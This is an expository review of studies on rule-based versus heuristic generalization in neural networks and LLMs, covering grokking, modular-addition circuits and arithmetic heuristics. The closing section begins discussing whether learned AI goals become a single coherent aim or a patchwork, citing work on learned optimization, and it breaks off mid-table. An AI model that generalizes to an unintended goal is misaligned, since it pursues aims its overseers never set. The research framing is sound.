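*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) uses an example in which a learner sees two or three coloured shapes labelled "dax" or "fep" and must then label a green circle. Colour is the feature that determines the label.

| Training set | Labelled objects | Colour rule | Shape rule | Analogy |
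|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond: dax; purple circle: fep | dax | fep | tie |
| Zero shot | green diamond: dax; purple diamond: fep | dax | doesn't fit | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond: dax; purple diamond: fep; purple circle: fep | dax | doesn't fit | tie |

Analogy here means counting shared features. After partial exposure, the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, so an analogical learner should choose each label about half the time. A learner with the colour rule should always choose "dax".

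With four objects and two labels, there are 16 possible labellings. The three partial-exposure examples rule out all but two, which differ only on the green circle. If the green circle is a dax, colour alone determines every label, but if it is a fep, "dax" means "green and a diamond", which takes two features. The test therefore measures whether a learner uses as few features as possible.

The measure is accuracy on the green circle after zero-shot training minus accuracy on it after partial exposure. Partial exposure adds only the purple circle to the training set. A colour rule already labels the purple circle correctly, so adding it should not change a rule learner's answer on the green circle.

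Most neural networks that Dasgupta and colleagues tried gave different answers when an irrelevant feature had appeared with only one of the two possible answers in training. One network judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network got 84% of the test reviews right. When half of the training reviews with one verdict contained the word and none with the other verdict did, accuracy fell to 30% on reviews that had the other verdict and contained the word. Part of this drop arose because the word was easier to detect than the verdict. But the researchers also compared several pairs of features in photographs of faces, and found a drop even after allowing for such differences.

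This means extra data can make a network less accurate. A network trained to recognize blond hair got 50% of blond men right when its training photographs included men with other hair colours but no blond men. When the researchers removed all the men from the training photographs, it got 68% right.

### Examples in the prompt and examples in the weights

A language model can learn from examples in training, which stores them in its weights, or from examples in its prompt, which leave the weights unchanged. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test both ways on small transformers they trained from scratch. The networks always followed the rule when the examples were in the weights, but when the examples were in the prompt, they split their answers evenly, as an analogical learner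 would.

A difference in storage may contribute to this. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) explains that a transformer builds a new memory for each prompt, which keeps everything that fits in its window. Examples held there don't have to be summarized. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) writes into a fixed number of bits. If it adjusts all the weights, the new data must share those bits with everything the model learned before. But Chan and colleagues' networks probably had plenty of room in their weights for a few labelled objects, so lack of space alone is unlikely to explain why they formed a rule there.

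The training sequences also affect whether a network follows a rule. Before the prompt test, the networks trained on sequences whose prompts always contained examples of the class in question, so comparing the new object with the examples was enough. Chan and colleagues point out that a rule would have worked equally well. When they instead trained a network on sequences that only a rule could solve, it followed the rule with new prompts too.

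They also put shape and colour words into prompts for the language models of the time. A model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, one with 7 billion less so, and one with 1 billion hardly at all. They suggest that natural language contains many rule-like patterns and that only large models learn this. If so, today's models may follow rules in the prompt more often, though they differ from the earlier models in more than size.

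The result for weights doesn't hold for all networks. Dasgupta and colleagues' networks also stored their examples in weights, but most of them generalized partly by analogy. The result comes from one kind of transformer and one kind of artificial data, which is too little evidence to conclude that networks in general learn rules in their weights.

### Questions by structure or by word order

English turns "the zebra does chuckle" into "does the zebra chuckle?" A learner could get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb, here "does", to the front. It could also move the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the correct rule. The two rules differ when another clause interrupts the sentence:

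| | Result |
|---|---|
| Statement | Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. |
| Move the main clause's auxiliary | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |

Both are rules, since each gives an answer for any such sentence. The word-order rule is a proxy that gives the same answers as the correct rule on simple sentences. So this test shows which rule a network has learned, while the green circle test shows whether it relies on a rule or on analogy.

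In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to repeat some sentences and turn others into questions. Sentences with words between the subject and its verb appeared only among those to repeat. The researchers used the same design for a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should agree with "zebra" and become "swims", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will write "swim".

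The table gives the median share of structure-based answers over 100 seeds. GRUs and LSTMs are networks that process a sentence one word at a time. The tree network combines words according to a diagram of the sentence's grammar.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| LSTM with attention by position | 5% | 0% |
| Tree network, correct diagrams | 99% | 94% |
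| Tree network, wrong diagrams | 5% | 7% |

The GRU with attention favoured grammatical structure on questions but not on tense, so it has no general preference for structure, and something about the question task must have helped it. Only the tree network with correct diagrams followed structure on both tasks. The plain GRU could learn the structural rule, because it learned to pick the right auxiliary every time when its training data included interrupted questions.

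These scores count only the first word of the question or the form of the main verb. On the interrupted questions, most networks rarely produced the whole sentence that either rule predicts, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. Even the tree network got the complete question right only 69% of the time. A score of 78% for structure therefore means only that the network usually chose the right auxiliary, not that it had learned the whole rule.

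### A hundred copies of BERT

The random seed can matter as much as the architecture. The verb results described earlier varied with the seed, and in the question experiment, one type of network gave structure-based answers between 17% and 90% of the time, depending on the seed.

The same thing happens with ordinary text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's 2018 language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. All 100 runs started from the same copy of BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer.

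A model can do well on MNLI by answering "yes" when the second sentence uses only words from the first. HANS, a test set by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, contains pairs where shortcuts like this fail. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary pairs | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
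| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The last two rows include only pairs where the answer is "no", and guessing would score 50%. On swapped sentences, you can't tell from the ordinary score whether a run will fail completely or do somewhat better than chance. On passives, every run failed, so whether a model learns the shortcut doesn't always depend on the seed.

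The runs that did better may have found a different kind of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and colleagues that grouped these 100 models by whether one could gradually change one model's weights into another's while keeping the error low. These groups nearly matched those based on HANS scores. We would not expect such a clear split if the models differed only in how much they used one shortcut.

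BERT is small by today's standards, and current models are unlikely to confuse who visited whom, so these scores are out of date. But the same problem applies to other models. A standard test drawn from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish between solutions that give the same answers on data from that source.

### When a run commits to one rule

Transformers have a mixed record on the question test. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), studies in 2021 and 2022 found that transformers followed word order. Murty and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could switch to the structural rule if training continued long enough. A year later, Ahuja and colleagues found that this happened only when they were trained to predict every word, as language models are.

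Qin and colleagues showed that, with the same architecture and objective, the training data can determine whether a network learns the structural rule. They trained small transformers with 50 seeds on each dataset and changed only the statements that the networks had to repeat. No run learned the rule when none of the statements were interrupted, but most did when all of them were, even though these statements don't show how to form a question. Interrupted sentences make it harder to predict a verb from the nearest noun, which probably leads the network to track structure.

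With a mixture of statements, many runs' accuracy on interrupted questions kept swinging up and down between checkpoints, while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. The runs that stabilized ended near either 0% or 100% on interrupted questions, a split that averaging over the seeds would hide.

The number of different sentence structures among the repeated statements had a separate effect. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the networks learned no general rule. They formed questions correctly from the structures they had trained on and failed on new ones. With about 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned one rule.

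When 99% of the statements were uninterrupted, though, more varied data led the networks to consistently follow the word-order rule. Variety made the networks more likely to learn a general rule, but not necessarily the right one. The grammar in these experiments had only 72 words, so the exact thresholds are unlikely to apply to large models.

### How many tasks before a general method?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained a network on small prediction problems. In each problem, a hidden set of eight numbers turns inputs into outputs, with some random noise. The network gets up to 16 examples in its prompt and must predict the next output. They varied how many different hidden sets occurred in training.

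A network can solve these problems by memorizing the training tasks and checking which one best fits the examples. It can also work out the hidden numbers from the examples alone, using ridge regression, a standard statistical method. To see the difference, suppose each task has one hidden number *w*, the only training tasks had *w* = 1 and *w* = 4, and the noise variance is 0.25. A new task has *w* = 2, and its prompt shows that an input of 1 gave an output of 2.

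The memorizing method weights each known task by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\text{error})^2}{2 \times 0.25}\right).$$

The task with *w* = 1 is off by 1 and gets a weight of e⁻², or 0.135. The task with *w* = 4 is off by 2 and gets e⁻⁸, or 0.0003. The weighted average is about 1.01. Ridge regression gives

$$\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + 0.25} = \frac{2}{1.25} = 1.6.$$

After four identical examples, ridge regression gives 1.88 and the memorizing method gives 1.00. With more examples, the memorizing method puts more weight on a wrong answer, because the right answer isn't on its list.

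With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorizing method. With more, they moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then increased the amount of training on a fixed set of tasks and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training brought the network closer to memorizing below the threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. The second result is surprising because the memorizing method always gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks. The threshold was higher for larger networks and lower with a stronger penalty on large weights.

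Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch by a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat the network's output as a weighted mixture of the two methods. The log odds in favour of memorizing after *N* training steps are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C.$$

Here Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing method's error is on the training tasks, and Δ*C* is how much more complex it is. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data each method needs and raised the compressed size to a fitted power. They also fitted *α* and *γ*, which set how fast evidence from training accumulates.

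Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network uses the general method. As training continues, the advantage in fit adds up and the network moves towards memorizing. With more tasks, the memorizing method has a longer list to store and usually a smaller advantage in fit, so the switch comes later. Setting *η* to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

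If *α* were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would make the switch take four times as long.

With only three fitted numbers for each setting, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, explaining 97% of their variation on average in the regression setting. It also matched the effect of size. Wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity and memorized more. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found a similar sequence in networks that predict chains of symbols. When the number of training chains was intermediate, the networks generalized for a while and then began to memorize.

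This order is the reverse of grokking, where the model memorizes first. A likely reason is that memorizing has a lasting advantage in error here, while in grokking both solutions can fit the training data.

The formula also casts doubt on Raventós and colleagues' threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, so models above the apparent threshold may also switch to memorizing if they were trained for longer. The drift could still be too slow to finish in any practical amount of training if the two methods give nearly the same answers. Wurgaft and colleagues also assume that compressed file size reflects how hard something is for a transformer to compute, which they acknowledge is crude.

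A similar trade-off appears in Bayesian statistics. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a result in which the score of a solution after *n* examples is roughly its error times *n*, plus its complexity times the logarithm of *n*, with lower scores better. Suppose the intended solution has an error 0.01 lower than a simpler, unintended one but a complexity 50 higher. The simpler one has the better score until 0.01*n* exceeds 50 ln *n*, at about 54,500 examples. A learner could therefore favour a simple unintended solution for a long time even though the intended one fits the data better. The result applies to ideal Bayesian learning, which ordinary training only approximates.

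### Planets without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions explained over 99.99% of the variation. Newton's law of gravity generates all these orbits from one formula, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

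The researchers tested whether the model had learned anything like this law by fine-tuning it to output the force on each planet, then using a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave another model the true positions, speeds and masses, the same procedure recovered the correct law. They conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

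However, the model could have predicted orbits without learning anything about forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and an ellipse is also a compact rule. A model that had learned to fit ellipses might predict forces badly.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that transformers can learn either kind of rule. They traced part of the original model's failure to its input format, which split each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins. The model had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so only roughly, so it could not compute distances accurately. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples. These networks fitted ellipses when given a long stretch of past positions, and represented the forces described by Newton's law when given only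 the most recent ones.

This leaves Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about the original model mostly intact, because five incompatible formulas and a distorted map are hard to reconcile with any single law. But it shows that their result does not reflect a general limit of transformers, and that whether a model knows Newton's law is a different question from whether it has a compact rule.

Every test in this section can distinguish only between the alternatives its designer thought of. A network that labels the green circle "fep" may be using analogy, or it may be using the two-feature rule "green and a diamond". The problem will be worse when researchers apply the design to goals, because many aims other than the intended one can fit the same rewarded behaviour.

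Vafa and colleagues also trained models on the board game Othello, and found that the models often reconstructed the board wrongly. They then widened the search for explanations by proposing a new one, that the models group together boards with the same legal moves. The errors fitted this well, since a wrongly reconstructed board often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The original training had only required the models to predict legal moves.

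## Damage and inspection: evidence from inside brains and networks

A learner's answers often fit both a rule and a list, even on carefully chosen test cases. Researchers can sometimes find out more by disabling part of the learner and seeing which answers it then gets wrong. In people, they have to rely on strokes and disease, which damage large and uneven areas of the brain, but they can choose exactly which part of a network to switch off, a method known as *ablation*.

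### Patients who lose one kind of verb

Suppose a stroke leaves a patient able to say "went" but not "walked". The stroke may have damaged a rule, or regular verbs may be harder to say, so any damage would affect them first. If another patient loses "went" but keeps "walked", difficulty alone can't explain both cases. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a *double dissociation*, and usually infer from it that the two abilities depend on partly separate parts of the brain.

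Michael Ullman and colleagues reported patients of both kinds. According to McClelland and Patterson, one patient with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere gave the right past tense for 69% of irregular verbs, 20% of regular verbs and 5% of invented ones. People with Parkinson's disease also did worse on regular verbs. Patients who had lost knowledge of word meanings had most trouble with irregular verbs. Pinker and Ullman took this as evidence that the memory and the rule in Pinker's account are separate systems.

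McClelland and Patterson explain the same patients with a single system that uses both the sound and the meaning of a verb. By their count, 177 of 181 irregular verbs are partly regular. "Kept" adds a *t*, as "stepped" does, and "sang" keeps the consonants of "sing". One network could therefore reuse many of the same connections for regular and irregular verbs.

Their main objection to the evidence for a damaged rule is that regular past tenses are harder to pronounce. In Ullman's test, the regular forms ended in 2.0 consonants on average and the irregular ones in 1.2. Helen Bird, working with Patterson, McClelland and others, found ten patients who did better on irregular verbs, then retested them on regular and irregular verbs that were equally complex to pronounce.

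| Correct answers | Irregular, unmatched | Regular, unmatched | Irregular, matched | Regular, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the past tense | 37% | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| Repeating a past tense | 68% | 47% | 65% | 64% |
| Reading a past tense aloud | 44% | 24% | 41% | 27% |

The repetition results are the most informative. Repeating "walked" doesn't require adding an ending, yet the patients had the same trouble with regular verbs, and it disappeared when the regular and irregular verbs were equally hard to say. In reading, the gap between the two kinds of verb shrank with this matching but remained, and the researchers attribute what was left to irregular forms such as "ground" and "rose" that are also names of things. Some shrinkage would be likely even without matching, because they had chosen patients with a large gap.

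In the Parkinson's study, the patients often garbled an invented verb ("pragged" for "plagged"), but they added the right ending to 91% of such verbs, which is hard to reconcile with a broken rule. Early reports described a family with a genetic disorder whose affected members had particular difficulty with regular verbs, but a later study with a longer and better-controlled list found equal difficulty with regular and irregular verbs.

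Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg tested the one-system account of the opposite pattern by damaging a network. The network took in the sounds of a verb and produced the sounds of its past tense. It also had a unit for the meaning of each known verb and one for "past tense". Damage to the meaning units mostly hurt performance on irregular verbs, while damage to the sound units mostly hurt performance on invented ones. "Take" sounds like "bake", so the network needs the meaning unit for "take" to produce "took". An invented verb has no meaning unit, so the network must rely on sound alone.

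A double dissociation can therefore arise without a separate rule. But the damaged network does have separable parts, for sound and for meaning, so the two sides disagree only about whether any such part contains a rule. The simulation reproduces a gap between irregular and invented verbs, but it does less to explain patients who fail on real regular verbs. To explain those patients, the one-system account depends mainly on the matched lists, which come from researchers on one side of the dispute.

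### A network that learns to add on a clock

The clearest case of a rule inside a network comes from modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a late improvement known as grokking.

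The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Storing each number as the cosine and sine of its angle gives (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. School trigonometry then gives the cosine and sine of the two angles added together:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B = 0.5\times 0 - (-0.87)\times 1 = 0.87$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B = (-0.87)\times 0 + 0.5\times 1 = 0.5$$

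These are the cosine and sine of 30°, where the 1 is, so 10 + 3 = 1.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and this result. With one hand on the clock, 1 scores 1.00, but its neighbours score 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. Adding another hand that moves five hours for every hour the first moves makes such an error much less likely.

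| Candidate answer | Score from first hand | Score from second hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The highest-scoring wrong answer now scores only half as much as the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five such hands, each turning at a different speed.

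Ablation confirmed this. Removing any one of the five speeds from the network's output sharply increased its error. Removing everything except the five reduced its error by 70%, so the remainder had been slightly harmful noise.

They also tested earlier checkpoints, both with only the five speeds and without them. Until about pass 1,400, the network simply memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, its answers on the training pairs depended increasingly on the trigonometric method, but its performance on new pairs barely changed. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the next stage, when training removed the memorized answers. Most of the rule was therefore in place before tests on new pairs showed it.

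### Why the network drops its list

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, or something similar. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, build their explanation on this penalty. Training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{error}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the last factor is the sum of the squared weights and *α* sets how much it counts. Once a network gets every training case right, it can still reduce the first term by giving its answers more confidently. That usually takes larger weights, which raise the second term.

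Suppose the network contains two *circuits*, or internal mechanisms, one that memorizes and one that computes the sum. Training will gradually strengthen the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, and weaken the other. The memorizing circuit needs more weight for every extra training case, while the general one does not. Linguists make the same break-even argument about rules and exceptions, using bits or search time instead of the size of the weights.

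Varma and colleagues argue that the delay requires the general circuit to be slower to learn as well as more efficient. In a simplified simulation, they found no delay when both circuits learned equally fast, and no generalization when the general circuit was less efficient.

The theory implies a critical number of training cases at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues used this to predict two effects that nobody had reported. The first, which they called *ungrokking*, is that a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing if it continues training on far fewer cases, even if it has already seen them. The second is that a network trained on close to the critical number of cases should settle on a mixture of the two circuits. Both effects appeared in their experiments, and one network trained near the critical number levelled off at 83% accuracy on new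 cases.

Successful predictions are better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. But the networks were small and the task had an exact rule with no exceptions, so we don't know how far the result extends to large models. If it did extend to them, the household robot could lose a general aim after long further training in a single flat, even if it was never rewarded for doing something different.

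### Two ways to cut the same clock

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network produces a different algorithm. They call the method described above "the Clock". The alternative, "the Pizza", takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding angles.

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is on a line through the centre at 15°. So is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1, such as 12 and 1, or 5 and 8. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This gets harder as the midpoint approaches the centre. For 12 and 1, the midpoint is 0.97 of the way out to the rim, but for 10 and 3 it is only 0.26. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre, so the network can't use it to find the sum.

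A network that uses the Pizza should therefore be less confident about numbers that are far apart on the circle, while the Clock's confidence should not depend on the gap. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks trained on a 59-hour clock, one with ordinary attention and one that gave both inputs fixed, equal attention. When they reduced the network with fixed attention to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, this network got only 33% of sums right and failed at particular gaps. With its three main circles it got 91%, because the circles fail at different gaps. The network with ordinary attention got 100% with three circles and behaved like a Clock.

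The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which ordinary attention makes easy, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the other layers can supply. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, and found sharp switches from one algorithm to the other. Some networks used neither.

Both methods generalize as rules do, because they work for every pair, apart from weak spots that extra circles can repair. Inspection can therefore reveal differences that hardly affect what a network does in new cases. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the various circuits as versions of one more abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the rotation method in an image generator that had grokked addition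 from pictures, so the method isn't limited to transformers that read number symbols.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models that learn arithmetic from ordinary text may work differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) examined four of them, including Llama3-8B, and concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor simple memorization.

To find which components matter, the researchers gave the model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model then shifts towards the second problem's answer, that component matters. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, where the later layers produce the answer. The researchers then tested individual neurons and found that about 200 in each of these layers, 1.5% of the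 total, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

Next they plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and looked for recognizable patterns. For 226 − 68 = 158, the active neurons included these:

- one that responds when the result is between 150 and 180
- one that responds when the result ends in 8
- one that responds when the second number is 5 to 25 more than a multiple of 50, as 68 is

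Other neurons responded when both numbers were equal, or promoted a few unrelated results of division. No single neuron identifies 158, and the answer comes from the combined weak effects of many neurons. The first two in the list narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178, and a third that responded to results with a remainder of 2 after division by 3 would leave only 158.

The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons by heuristic type, then switched off one type at a time. They compared the effect on problems that the heuristic should help with and problems it shouldn't, using only problems the model had previously got right.

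| Average accuracy after switching off one heuristic | Related problems | Unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The damage is selective but incomplete, as we would expect if several heuristics contribute to each answer. In a second experiment, the researchers used the heuristics alone to predict which neurons each problem would need. Switching those off lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even at the earliest checkpoint that could do arithmetic well. So the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier rule.

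The heuristic labels are loose. The researchers chose the patterns by eye and counted a neuron as an instance of a heuristic if at least 60% of its strongest responses matched the pattern. They acknowledge that people may see categories that they already have in mind when they look for patterns.

### Trigonometry in the same models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a slightly newer Llama, and described them very differently. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a helix, the paper's name for a straight line combined with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 27, its positions on the circles show that it is odd, 2 more than a multiple of 5, 7 more than a multiple of 10 and about a quarter of the way to 100.

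To test it, they replaced the model's real activity for a number with the closest point on the fitted helix. In GPT-J, the replacement had 86% of the real activity's effect on the answer, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads copy the two helices to the final position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They take this to be the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one method among several.

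These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever the result ends in 8 has a pattern that repeats every 10, as would a neuron reading the 10-circle. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading a circle with a longer period or the straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of such waves, and the modelled neurons achieved about three-quarters of the performance of the real ones. The heuristics could therefore be the individual parts of a roughly trigonometric method, though neither paper tests this directly.

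The two papers disagree about how far the neurons carry out a single method, and the range of problems each studied matters here. Kantamneni and Tegmark's case is strongest for adding numbers below 100. The helix described division, multiplication and solving a simple equation less well. GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, so even its trigonometric method may apply only to small numbers. Nikankin and colleagues covered all four operations and larger numbers, where a patchwork is more likely to show. GPT-J got 80.5% of two-digit sums right, and its errors could come from either a patchwork with weak spots or a single method with noisy parts.

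### Newer tests of the heuristics

Heuristics could also be local to a format, with one set for symbols and another for word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this on three Llama-3 models. The largest model's accuracy on multiplication was 97% in Python code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. Yet many of the same neurons were important in all three formats.

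When the model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. Because the shared neurons promote particular answers, copying their activity may just copy the answer. The result shows that these neurons can carry the right answer in any format, but it doesn't explain why they fail to do so in some.

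Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model with a rule would convert both to the same unit. The difference between the two lengths, on a scale of powers of ten, is then

$$(\log 110 - \log 1.2) + (\log 0.01 - \log 1) = 1.96 - 2.00 = -0.04,$$

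so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Accuracy was high when this total was far from zero and dropped sharply close to it.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict which answer a model would favour. For close comparisons of metric lengths, two crude cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) explained 76% of the variation in one model's preferences. The true difference in length explained only 2%, but it hardly varies among close comparisons, which limits how much it could explain. Changing the model's internal record of the two cues also steered its answers better than changing its record of the converted lengths. The researchers note that their methods don't rule out other mechanisms.

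All these studies make the model answer immediately. A model that writes out its working can convert the units in one step and compare them in the next. Sasaki and colleagues note that their methods don't easily carry over to such models. To learn how a current model does arithmetic, researchers would therefore have to study its written steps as well as its neurons.

### When a list is complete enough to act as a rule

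A collection of narrow detectors can add perfectly within a limited range. A network could have 31 detectors, one for each possible remainder when a sum is divided by 7, by 11 or by 13. Since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, every number from 0 to 1,000 has its own combination of remainders. For 158, they are 4, 4 and 2. The network would get every sum up to 1,000 right, although no single detector identifies the sum. Above 1,000 it would give wrong answers, such as 299 for 600 + 700, because 299 and 1,300 leave the same remainders.

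Whether this network has a rule depends on the level at which we describe it. Its individual neurons look like a list of heuristics, but together they compute addition within the network's range. Each detector is also a small rule, since it has to respond to every pair of numbers whose sum leaves a certain remainder. The unit comparisons raise the same difficulty. If a model recorded both differences exactly and weighted them equally, their sum would be the correct answer, so the cues are heuristics only because the model uses them crudely.

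A rule can also look like a patchwork when we analyse it with the wrong mathematics. Networks that learn to multiply on a clock seemed to use a messy mixture of all possible frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the method looked messy because researchers had analysed multiplication with tools suited to addition. On a 7-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, once we drop multiples of 7. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, they found that the network's method was simple. Researchers may therefore fail to find a rule only because they analysed the network in the wrong terms.

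McClelland and Patterson make a similar concession about verbs. They allow that experiments might not be able to distinguish a network from a model whose rules are graded, strengthen with experience, and draw on sound, meaning and stored words. The model's rules might then be a summary of what the network's connections do.

For predicting behaviour, the label matters less than how many cases each part covers and what happens outside them. Ablation can help show how many cases a part covers. If engineers switch off part of the household robot and it stops picking up paper but tidies everything else, it probably has a local rule for paper. If switching off another part stops all tidying, that part may contain a single aim, or it may be something every action needs, such as control of the arm. The patients who couldn't say "walked" raised the same problem, and as with them, a further test can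 help. The engineers can check whether the robot can still pick up a cup when asked.

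## Arguments: will a learned goal be compact or a patchwork?

Much of the debate about learned goals concerns which kind training should produce in theory, because it began when there were few trained agents worth inspecting. Filan (2023), interviewing Quintin Pope, asked whether advanced AI would ruthlessly pursue one coherent aim or have a jumble of desires that depend on context. A single aim that applies in every situation would be a rule in the sense used for verbs, and the jumble would be a list of heuristics.

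### The case for a compact goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that training may produce a system that searches through possible plans and picks the one that scores highest on an objective stored inside it. Useful behaviour alone doesn't show that a system works this way, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without comparing any plans.

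One argument concerns variety. Training can tune a system's responses in advance, or it can build a search that works out a response on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues measure both in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. The total that goes into each situation is

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,$$

where *P* is the effort training has available, *N* is the number of situations, *x* is the amount of search the system does in each one, and *f*(*x*) is the cost of building a search that strong. Training has to divide its remaining effort among all *N* situations, but the system can apply its whole search to each.

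They don't specify *f*. If *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², the best amount of search is *N*/2, up to a maximum of 100.

| Situations | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

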